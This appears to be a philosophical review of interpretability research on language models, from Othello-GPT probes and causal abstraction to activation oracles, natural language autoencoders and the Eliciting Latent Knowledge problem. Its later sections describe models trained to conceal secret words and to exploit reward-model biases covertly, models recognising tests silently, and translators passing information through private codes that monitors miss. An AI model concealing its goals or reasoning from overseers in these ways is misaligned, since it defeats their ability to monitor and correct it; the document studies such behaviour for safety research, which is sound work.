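Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives four conditions that he considers jointly sufficient, and the possibility of misrepresentation isn't among them. He requires instead that the information enable robust behaviour and that the state play a causal role in producing it. The behaviour need not be successful, because someone who always holds a map upside down will reliably get lost and is still using a map. He defines the information that a state $R$ carries about a feature $z$ as the reduction in uncertainty

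$$I(R, z) = H(R) - H(R \mid z)$$

This measure helps to explain why "mine" describes the vector better than "black". Suppose that a disc is equally likely to be black or white, whoever's turn it is. The vector then carries one bit of information about whether the disc is "mine" and none about whether it is black. If we also know whose turn it is, the vector carries one bit about each. So the amount of information we find about a disc's colour can depend on whether we measure one part of the network or several parts together.

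None of these conditions makes a representation a belief. Yetman leaves open whether language models represent the world or only features of text. Chalmers points out that finding the concepts active in a system is not enough to identify the propositions it represents. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active, the system might be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Othello-GPT's code provides more information than a list of active concepts, because it connects each state with a particular square. Calling it a belief about the board would still require an account of the network's attitude to what it encodes.

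### The whole board or only the legal moves

In every intervention so far, the researchers judged success by the moves the network predicted. Two boards can differ by a disc and still allow the same moves. A network that treated such boards as the same would predict moves just as well as one that used the whole board.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested how networks learn new tasks about the board. They randomly labelled each board 0 or 1, trained a network further on a few lists of moves with these labels, and looked at how it labelled other lists. They repeated this with many sets of labels and measured two tendencies. A network that relies on the board should give the same label to two lists that lead to the same board, and should often give different labels to lists that lead to different boards. The table shows some of the scores, where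 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than an uninformative network.

| Network | Treats the same board alike | Tells different boards apart |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, no Othello training | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Transformer, trained on Othello | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Simple recurrent network, no Othello training | 0.23 | 0.99 |
| Simple recurrent network, trained on Othello | 0.63 | 0.80 |

The transformer, which has the same basic design as Othello-GPT, did no better on the first measure after Othello training and did worse on the second. Trained networks of all five designs also treated different boards more alike if the boards allowed the same moves. When Vafa and colleagues trained a network to output the board, it often got squares wrong but still produced a board with the correct legal moves. They concluded that the networks often recover only enough of the board to calculate the next move.

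This seems to conflict with a probe that reads 99.6% of squares correctly. Differences between the networks may partly explain it. Vafa and colleagues report that their networks' first choices were legal about 90% of the time, compared with 99.99% for Othello-GPT. A probe can also read information that the network doesn't rely on. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the thirtieth move, the network often settled on the right legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where their probes could first read the whole board correctly. It may use shortcuts when few squares are empty. Changing the board inside the network late in the game still changed its moves, with 0.11 errors on average compared with 1.99 without the change, so it was still using the board at least to some extent.

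A network may also represent more than it relies on when it learns something new. If a good Othello player is given a few positions with random labels and asked to guess the rule, the player may see every disc and still guess that the rule is about the available moves. Similarly, the labelling experiment shows that the networks rely on legal moves when they generalise, but not that they fail to represent the rest of the board. It is still a reason to be cautious about saying that Othello-GPT represents "the board", because the interventions show only that the network uses discs that affect the next move.

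### Abilities that are lost together

Gareth Evans considered a similar test for human speakers in *Reply: Semantic Theory and Tacit Knowledge* (1981). He asked how two theories of a speaker's language could differ if they gave every sentence the same meaning. His example is a language with ten names, ten predicates and a hundred sentences, each made of one name and one predicate. In a smaller version with two of each, the name "a" refers to John and "b" to Harry, while the predicate "F" means bald and "G" means happy.

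One theory simply lists the sentences:

- "Fa" is true if and only if John is bald.
- "Ga" is true if and only if John is happy.
- "Fb" is true if and only if Harry is bald.
- "Gb" is true if and only if Harry is happy.

The second theory has an entry for each of the four words, and a rule that a sentence is true if and only if its predicate applies to whatever its name refers to. The four lines above follow from this theory too, so no question about what a sentence means could favour either theory. For Evans's full language, the first theory has 100 entries, while the second has 20 entries and the rule.

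Evans suggested that the theories give different accounts of how a speaker's abilities are organised. If each entry in a theory corresponds to a state of the speaker, the theories make different predictions about how the speaker learns and loses those abilities.

| What happens | If the speaker has a state for each sentence | If the speaker has a state for each word |
|---|---|---|
| An injury destroys one state | The speaker loses one sentence | The speaker loses every sentence with a certain word, such as "Fa" and "Ga" |
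| Someone explains that "Fc" means Mary is bald | The speaker learns one sentence | The speaker also understands "Gc" |

A speaker of the first kind could lose "Fa" and "Ga" together by bad luck. But if an injury destroyed ten of the full language's hundred sentences at random, the chance that they would be exactly the ten containing "a" is about one in 17 trillion.

As Crispin Wright (1986) describes the view, a speaker's knowledge consists of dispositions to form beliefs about what sentences mean, and a satisfactory theory of meaning must reflect the causal structure of the physical states behind these dispositions. This requirement gives us a reason to choose between theories that Quine's linguist would treat as equally good. Quine's linguist knows everything a speaker would say, but an injury changes the speaker's dispositions, and how they change is evidence about what caused the original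 dispositions.

The Othello experiments apply this test with much more control than an injury allows. The researchers could change the network's state for one square and alter all the predictions that depended on that square, while leaving the others nearly intact. They could then undo the change and try another square. If the network had a separate state for each list of moves, changing one state would affect its predictions for that list only.

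Evans's test also applies to the version of the part manual that adds "undetached part of" to each ordinary translation. If the speaker performed this extra step, an injury might remove it and change how the speaker understood every phrase translated this way. If no state corresponds to the step, that version is a poor account of how the speaker understands the language. But a defender could instead assign rabbit parts directly to the states we thought stood for rabbits. The same abilities would then be lost together under either translation, so the test wouldn't help us choose between them.

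### Several explanations that pass every test

The argument from causal structure assumes that inspecting a network reveals one structure. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption on networks so small that they could list almost every possible explanation. They trained one network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of A and B is true.

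Several algorithms compute XOR from simpler steps. One computes "A or B" and "A and B", and outputs true if the first is true and the second is false. Another computes "A but not B" and "B but not A", and outputs true if either is true.

| A | B | A or B | A and B | A but not B | B but not A | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
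| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

To test for the first algorithm, an investigator chooses some neurons that may carry "A and B", then runs the network on A = 1, B = 0 but sets these neurons to the activations they have when both inputs are 1. If the network uses the algorithm and these neurons carry "A and B", its answer should change from 1 to 0. Researchers call this replacement an interchange intervention, and an explanation passes if the network gives the predicted answer for every such replacement.

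When Méloux and colleagues tried two candidate algorithms for XOR, 159 ways of matching them to neurons passed perfectly, including some for each algorithm. They also started from the network and found 85 parts that still computed XOR after they removed everything else. On average, each part had about 536 interpretations that assigned a logical step to every neuron and fitted all its activations.

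The problem grew with the size of the network. Increasing the size of the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of interpretations found by the second method from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several logical tasks reduced the number, presumably because the network had less spare capacity, but didn't eliminate the problem. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 parts that could each do the job of those layers.

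Not all of these explanations conflict over content. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible even if they describe the same algorithm in different neurons, and a network with spare capacity may well compute the same thing twice. If two explanations describe different algorithms, the network may contain both. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) that researchers shouldn't expect a network to have one true division into parts, any more than biologists expect this of an organism. Different divisions can be useful for different purposes.

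That answer is less satisfying when one set of neurons has hundreds of interpretations. If the same neuron can stand for "A or B" or for "A but not B", we still don't know what it represents. The researchers had the network's complete weights and activations, so there was no hidden fact about it left to discover. Either the interpretation is indeterminate or the tests are too weak. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter tests, such as requiring an explanation to account for every state of the network and to justify leaving any part out.

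### Matching any algorithm to any network

Large networks often spread a piece of information over many neurons, so researchers first transform the activations with a function that may gather it in one place. They make the exchange there and convert the result back. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) call this function an alignment map. They prove that if the map can be any reversible function, under certain conditions every algorithm for a task matches every network that performs the task.

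The argument relies mainly on two of the conditions. Different inputs must produce different activations at every layer, and every layer must have some activations that lead to each possible output. A sufficiently complicated map can then identify the exact input from the activations and calculate the value of any step in the algorithm. After an exchange, it can convert the result into activations that produce the algorithm's answer. The other conditions are that the possible inputs can be listed, that the network has enough layers and neurons for the algorithm's steps, and that it already gives the right answers.

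This makes Harding's first two conditions far too easy to meet, because the map is almost entirely responsible for meeting them. Information about the algorithm's steps can be recovered through the map because the input determines those steps, and the intervention succeeds because the map yields activations that make it succeed.

Sutter and colleagues showed that this can happen in practice. They gave language models with 31 to 410 million parameters sentences that introduce two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and end with "Kristi gave it to". The models had to predict "Juana". The algorithm they compared with the models has one internal step, which records the order of the names. With a powerful non-linear map, the algorithm matched untrained models perfectly, even though those models answered at random. It also matched small trained models that had failed to learn the task.

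The same objection has less force against the first Othello experiment. Its probe was also non-linear, but it failed on an untrained network, whereas the maps of Sutter and colleagues succeeded on one. The objection has even less force against the linear code that Nanda and colleagues found, because a linear probe has little capacity to compute the board state on its own.

### What could justify a preference for linear codes

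The theorem doesn't apply if researchers allow only linear maps, as most do. They need a reason for this restriction besides the convenience of its results. Nanda and colleagues suggest one. Each layer of a network begins by multiplying its input by a matrix, so a neuron can pick out a linear feature in a single step. The rest of the network can therefore read a linear code easily. If representation requires use, it makes sense to look for information in a form that the network can readily use.

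However, a network also applies non-linear functions, so later layers could decode information that isn't stored linearly. Sutter and colleagues see no reason in principle why all information should be stored linearly, and cite evidence that some of it isn't. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes small recurrent networks that store sequences in clearly non-linear "onion" patterns, but says that nobody has found a non-linear code playing a causal role in a pretrained large language model. That supports the restriction to linear codes as a working assumption, although researchers who mostly use linear methods will mostly find linear codes.

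The experiments of Sutter and colleagues provide some further support. Their 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task with the names only after about 3,000 training steps. The most powerful non-linear maps matched the algorithm perfectly throughout training, but the success of linear maps followed the model's own performance much more closely. The researchers were inclined to take this as evidence for linear codes but admitted that they couldn't justify this formally. Even linear maps sometimes did better than the model, which suggests that they were also doing part of the task.

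Another difficulty with relying on linearity is that whether a code is linear depends on which property we name. In the Othello model, the same activations are a non-linear code for "black" and a linear code for "mine". Nanda and colleagues give the example of a neuron that carries the square of the distance between two objects. This is a non-linear code for distance and a linear code for distance squared, which may be the more natural property in a network that calculates gravity. With enough freedom to invent properties, we could describe any code as linear. We would therefore have to restrict the properties as well as the maps, and Lewis's ranking of natural properties would be one way to do so.

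A better reason to reject complicated maps is that they often fail on new cases. When Sutter and colleagues tested their non-linear maps on sentences with names the maps hadn't been trained on, the maps no longer produced a match. The changes to Othello-GPT, by contrast, worked even on boards that no legal game could produce. We should expect this kind of generalisation if the structure belongs to the network and not to the map, and we can ask for it without assuming that codes are linear. But it comes in degrees, since Sutter and colleagues' maps did generalise to new sentences with familiar names.

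Some rival interpretations generalise perfectly. Rotating an Othello board by 180 degrees leaves the starting position unchanged and turns every legal game into another legal game. We could therefore interpret the network's word "C4" as referring to F5, and reassign every other square in the same way, as in Putnam's exchange of referents. The code for the board would be just as linear, and every intervention would have the predicted effect.

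## Translating a model's activations into English

The researchers who probed Othello-GPT knew what to look for, because every square has to be empty, "mine" or "yours". Nobody has a similar list of what a chatbot might represent. Several recent tools instead turn a model's activations into English text. They are translation manuals in nearly Quine's sense, except that they pair English with lists of numbers rather than sentences in another language. So we can ask, as Quine did, whether two manuals could be equally good and still conflict.

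### How three translators work

An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, made each oracle from a copy of the model they wanted to study. A question to the oracle contains placeholder tokens. At each one, the researchers take an activation $v$ from the studied model, rescale it, and add it to the oracle's own activation $h$:

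$$h' = h + \|h\|\,\frac{v}{\|v\|}$$

The oracles were trained on about a million examples with known answers. In some, the oracle had to answer questions about the studied model's hidden instructions, such as an instruction to talk like a pirate. In others, it had to answer a yes-or-no question about a text, or give the words just before or after the point where the activation came from.

A natural language autoencoder works without questions. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a model together. The verbaliser receives an activation $h$ and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor sees only the description and tries to recover the activation. If $\hat{h}$ is its attempt and $\bar{h}$ is the average activation, the pair's score is

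$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \hat{h}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar{h}\|^2}$$

The score is 0 if the reconstructor does no better than always guessing the average, and 1 if it is always exactly right. The researchers first trained both copies on summaries of texts that Claude Opus 4.5 had written, which gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning then raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

The Jacobian lens, which Sutradhar and Roger used to look for signs of "false", doesn't involve training a second model. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, calculated how a small change to an activation at layer $\ell$ alters the model's final activations at that position and later ones. Averaging over a thousand prompts gave a matrix $J_\ell$ for each layer. Applying the lens means computing

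$$\text{lens}(h) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h)\big)$$

where $W_U$ is the matrix that the model itself uses to turn final activations into a score for each token. The output is a ranked list of words that the activation would, on average, dispose the model to produce now or later. This is close to what Carnap hoped to do with the robot's blueprint, since it calculates a disposition from the mechanism. But it approximates the rest of the network by a single matrix, and it covers only words that are single tokens.

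### Secrets that the text does not contain

An oracle could give good answers without telling us anything about the model's state. It might use the activation to recover the text the model was reading, then answer as any reader of that text would. Researchers call this text inversion, and *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) notes that it makes oracles hard to evaluate.

Karvonen and colleagues therefore tested their oracles on models with secrets. Other researchers had trained 20 versions of a Google model to help users guess a word without saying it. The oracle named the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading activations. It had been trained only on the original model's activations, so it couldn't have learned the secrets in training. It also did better than earlier activation-reading methods on two other kinds of secret. On one of the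 three kinds, though, the best method that used only the model's outputs did better than the oracle. That method had the model continue a text beginning "The secret is".

In another test, the researchers trained models on invented facts about 100 fictional people, such as Maria Silva's favourite food. They took activations from a prompt containing only a name and asked the oracle about the person. Oracles for three open models answered about 14% of questions correctly, and one for Claude Haiku 3.5 answered 35%. The models themselves got over 80% right when asked directly, but did little better than guessing on yes-or-no versions of the same questions. The activations may not have contained much of the information the oracle was asked for.

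Autoencoders can find secret words too. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that when models concealed the word "moon", "ship" or "snow", descriptions of their activations included it at 14 to 27% of positions. The same text led to different words depending on which model had processed it, so text inversion can't explain this. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) subtracted the original model's activations from those of the secret-keeping version and translated the difference, which recovered the word for most of their models.

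Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested a harder case, using a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained on fabricated documents. The documents had taught it that reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, share 52 biases, including favouring recipes that contain chocolate. Further training had taught it to exploit most of these biases and conceal that it was doing so. AI agents that could use an autoencoder sometimes discovered this hidden motive without seeing any training data. However, the verbaliser had started as a copy of the same model, so some of what it wrote may have come from knowledge of the documents already in its weights rather than from the activation.

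### Editing the translation

If a description captures something a model uses, changing the description should let us change what the model does. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this on a rhyming couplet whose first line ends "grab it". Before Claude Opus 4.6 began the second line, descriptions of its activations mentioned a rabbit. The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" in a description and changed related words to match. They ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor, then added the difference between the two results to the model's activations. With a strong enough change, the model stopped using "rabbit" as its rhyme and usually ended the line with "mouse" or "house", though the intervention worked only about half the time.

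Since the edited description contained "mouse", the intervention might only have made that word more likely. A second experiment is less open to this objection. Under the model's instructions, even numbers earned a reward, and when a user asked for an odd number, the model nearly always gave an even one. When the researchers edited the descriptions so that even numbers earned a penalty, the model gave odd numbers much more often. The edit didn't mention which number the model should choose, so this is decent evidence that the description captured something about the reward. But small changes to the instructions could remove the original behaviour.

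Gurnee and colleagues made similar swaps using the Jacobian lens. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. When they swapped the lens's direction for "soccer" with its direction for "rugby", the model named rugby. Across 14 categories, such swaps put the new word among the model's five most likely answers 88% of the time.

The researchers also made a separate vector for each concept from the model's activations when someone asked about it, and split the vector into two parts. The part made up of a few lens directions accounted for only 6 or 7% of the vector's variation, but exchanging it succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 5% for the rest. We should expect lens directions to affect what the model reports, because the lens is designed to find whatever disposes a model to say a word. It is more surprising that so little of the concept's vector has this effect.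 A translation of everything a model could report might therefore leave out most of what its activations contain.

### Does the model think it is being tested?

Safety researchers want to know whether a model recognises a test without mentioning it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 random positions from each of Claude Opus 4.6's responses and counted the response as showing awareness if the description of the activations at any position referred to an evaluation. On ten of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of responses showed awareness by this measure. In seven of these ten, the model never mentioned being tested in its output. The method also flagged two of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both conversations about designing evaluations.

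Nobody can check directly whether the model believed it was being tested, so the researchers made test prompts more realistic, which should weaken such a belief. The measured awareness fell or stayed the same. Adding a vector associated with being tested raised the measured awareness, and subtracting the vector lowered it. The measure therefore tracks something related to the belief, but it could equally track how much the prompt resembles a test. The researchers caution that a reading of 20% doesn't mean the model has a credence of 0.2 that it is being tested.

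Someone reading a description also has to work out the model's attitude to what it mentions. The word "deception" could refer to something the model was doing, considering or avoiding. In one case, a faulty calculator tool returned 492 for a problem whose answer was 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. Some descriptions referred to deception at the reported answer, but none did before it. Partly because of where the word appeared, the researchers concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy and wasn't planning to deceive anyone.

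### Right about the theme, wrong about the details

Autoencoders often invent details. For example, one description of a text about Korean historical records included a chronicle that the text didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's general theme were right more often than specific claims. Claims that recurred at neighbouring positions were also more likely to be true. The rate of false claims stayed roughly the same throughout training, even as the reconstruction score rose.

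*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) investigated how false details survive. Dingeto changed one specific claim at a time in descriptions from an autoencoder for a Qwen model, and measured whether the reconstruction got noticeably worse. Only about 2% of the claims made a noticeable difference. This is a lower bound, since the test also missed many facts that the activations were known to contain. A separate probe recovered specific facts much less reliably than general themes, which suggests that many of the details weren't in the activation. The verbaliser had to write something specific, and the reconstruction score hardly depended on which details it wrote.

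In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) tested whether descriptions help a reader reject a plausible falsehood. For each of about 95 conversations per model, a language model wrote one true account and several false versions that changed one or two claims. Another language model then ranked the accounts using only a description of an activation. The table shows its score with different kinds of evidence, where 0% is the result with mismatched evidence and 100% is a perfect ranking. The logit lens is a simpler predecessor of the Jacobian lens.

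| Evidence | Improvement |
|---|---|
| The conversation itself | 92–100% |
| Autoencoder's description | 12% for Qwen, about 25% for Gemma |
| Activation oracle's answer | 19% |
| Logit lens's list of words | at most 7% |

The descriptions were much better for identifying which conversation an activation came from. We should expect this, because the training never requires a description to rule out a similar but false alternative. The oracle received only a general request, without the rival accounts, so a more specific question might have helped.

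Anyone who has the conversation can settle these cases without a translator. Denamganaï also tested whether the autoencoders could report that a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer, which the conversation doesn't settle. The correct label came from running the model again without the hint. A linear probe could find this information in the activations of both models, but the autoencoders' descriptions never mentioned the hint.

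### Different English with the same score

Denamganaï proves that a reconstruction score can't fix what the words in a description mean. Let $\sigma$ be any reversible way of rewriting texts, such as exchanging "rabbit" and "mouse" throughout. We can apply $\sigma$ to everything the verbaliser $V$ writes and have the reconstructor $R$ undo it first:

$$V'(h) = \sigma(V(h)), \qquad R'(z) = R(\sigma^{-1}(z))$$

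Then

$$R'(V'(h)) = R(\sigma^{-1}(\sigma(V(h)))) = R(V(h))$$

Every reconstruction is the same as before, so the score is also the same. But someone reading the English would now conclude that the model is planning to write about a mouse.

The argument resembles Putnam's exchange of cats and cherries, but Putnam's reinterpretation applies to everybody's words, whereas this one applies only to the words passed between the two halves of an autoencoder. The descriptions are supposed to be in ordinary English, so we can call "mouse" wrong without solving Putnam's problem. We can also detect such a code by giving the description to a reconstructor that never trained with the verbaliser.

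Dingeto did this with small networks trained on artificial stories whose true content was known. In all five standard training runs, the verbaliser and reconstructor developed private codes, in which the reconstruction depended on false wording. With an independent reconstructor, the share of coded claims that mattered to the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true claims continued to matter.

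Larger autoencoders seem less prone to this. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased descriptions or translated them into French, the scores fell only slightly. To survive these changes, a code would have to swap meanings and not just words, so that the reconstructor also treated "small rodent" as a description of a rabbit. Denamganaï found signs of private conventions in the autoencoder for Gemma but not in the one for Qwen. The descriptions stay in English mainly because training starts with summaries. Without them, some of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' early runs produced garbled text while the score went up.

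The initial summaries also affect how the verbaliser describes activations. The instructions for writing them asked for the features that a language model would use to predict the next words, so it isn't surprising that many descriptions are about genres, formats and expected phrases. With different instructions, a verbaliser might describe the same activation as a belief that the user is Russian, instead of an expectation of text by a Russian speaker. If the reconstructor could recover the activation equally well from both descriptions, the score would be no reason to prefer either. They are like the rival translations of "Rabbits eat grass", one about rabbits and the other about what people write. Whoever wrote the instructions would be choosing between them, as Quine thought the linguist chooses "rabbit".

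Denamganaï cites an experiment by Zhang and Turner that comes close to testing this. They started an autoencoder on implausible claims. It reached nearly the same reconstruction score as a standard one, although judges found only about a tenth as many of its claims plausible. So two quite different English renderings can score almost equally well in practice. Since many of the claims were probably false, this is better evidence that the score is too weak a test than that several translations are correct.

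Nobody seems to have published a direct measurement of how often independently trained verbalisers contradict each other about the same activation. Exchanging reconstructors tests whether another network can use a description, but not whether another verbaliser would have written a compatible one. Researchers could measure this by training several verbalisers from different starting summaries and counting contradictions, especially among claims that can't be checked against any text. Agreement would be only partly reassuring, since copies of one model may describe activations in similar ways.

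*Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (Feng, 2026) avoids the problem of private codes by having a model write example texts that should strongly activate a given direction in another model's activations. Anyone can check an example by running the other model on it. The texts activated 89% of a set of features that hadn't been used in training. The method gives something like a sample of Quine's stimulus meaning, the stimulations that prompt a speaker to assent to a sentence. But a person still has to say what the examples have in common, and texts about rabbits can't settle whether that is rabbits or undetached rabbit parts, because every such text is about both.

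### The diamond in the vault

In 2021 Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center set out the most demanding version of this problem in the report *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They imagined an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. Part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions. A thief might take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The predictor may represent the theft internally, since this helps it forecast the video, but a person watching the video would think the diamond was safe.

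We could train another network, a reporter, to read the predictor's activations and answer "Is the diamond in the vault?" We would have to train it on cases where people know the answer. At least two kinds of reporter could answer all of those cases correctly. A direct translator answers according to what the predictor represents, while a human simulator gives the answer a person would reach from the video.

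| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody enters | Diamond | yes | yes |
| A thief takes the diamond in full view | Empty stand | no | no |
| A thief takes it and leaves a picture | Diamond | no | yes |

Examples like the first two can't distinguish the reporters. If people label the third example and the picture fools them, the training data will favour the human simulator. The table below gives some remedies that Christiano, Cotra, Xu and others considered.

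| Remedy | Why it might help | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Give the people who label examples better tools | Fewer tricks will fool them | The reporter can simulate people with better tools, and some tricks may still work |
| Prefer simpler reporters | Simulating a person is complicated | Translating very unfamiliar concepts may be more complicated |
| Prefer faster reporters | A translator can reuse the predictor's work | Translation may take longer than a good enough simulation |
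| Penalise reliance on the predicted video | The human simulator needs to know what people will see | It can work this out from earlier steps in the predictor's computation |
| Reward answers that help another AI system | The truth is more useful than a mistaken conclusion | The reporter can give the human answer and hide extra information in its wording |

The three authors considered a remedy inadequate if they could describe a plausible way for training to produce a human simulator anyway. A remedy that fails this strict standard might still work in practice. By the end of their report, they had not found a remedy that met it.

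The problem is mainly one of underdetermination, because the authors assume that the predictor knows where the diamond is. The two reporters give opposite answers about the picture, and someone could open the vault to see which is right. Quine's problem would arise if the predictor's concepts were so unlike ours that several direct translators were possible, each matching "diamond" to a different pattern in the predictor's activations. If those translators always gave the same answers, opening the vault wouldn't tell us which one had translated the predictor correctly.

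Activation oracles closely resemble reporters, since they learn from questions with known answers. Text inversion is a simple form of human simulation. Natural language autoencoders don't need human answers, and they resemble the last remedy in the table because the verbaliser is rewarded for helping the reconstructor. Dingeto's private codes are the failure listed beside that remedy. A verbaliser could also leave out the theft if mentioning it hardly improved the reconstruction.

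The tests with secret words show some progress, since translators can sometimes report information that isn't in the text and that the model doesn't give when asked. But the researchers knew the secrets, so they could tell which answers were right. Denamganaï's test with hints is more like the vault, because a person couldn't work out the answer from what they could read. The translators did badly on that test, although a probe trained on the right labels succeeded.

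Dingeto proposes training the studied model itself so that chosen facts remain easy to read from its activations. In a small language model trained this way, a separate probe scored 0.96 at distinguishing a description's true claims from its false ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When an adversary rewrote descriptions to include false claims while keeping a high reconstruction score, the probe still scored 0.95, compared with 0.51 for a probe on a model without the special training. This is a useful check on a translator, but somebody has to choose the facts in advance and label them correctly, and we don't have those labels in the vault.

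### How far the developers trust their translators

Karvonen and colleagues warn that their oracles often guess wrongly and don't indicate uncertainty. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had similar trouble with oracles they trained, whose scores changed by up to ten percentage points when they reworded a question. They advise reading an autoencoder's descriptions for recurring themes and confirming any important conclusion by another method. For instance, when Claude Opus 4.6 unexpectedly answered English prompts in Russian, descriptions of its activations kept mentioning Russian, so the researchers looked for faulty training examples. They found prompts that had been translated into English but paired with answers in the original language.

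They measured false claims only about what was in the text, because those are the claims they could check. They acknowledge that claims about the model's own thinking may be unreliable in ways these measurements don't reveal. The verbaliser might also use an activation to infer something that the studied model never inferred.

Researchers are still improving the tools. Gurnee and colleagues describe the Jacobian lens as imperfect, and its output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of a model's layers. In *Circuits Updates* (October 2026), Ayonrinde and Lindsey introduced a version that groups similar activations, fits a matrix to each group and mostly discards the groups that give poor results. It more reliably found the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning.

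Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) explains why the developers are using such tools before they have solved these problems. Lindsey reports that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their output may reveal less. Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to explain networks completely, which has proved difficult, and has found it more manageable to turn activations into text. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.
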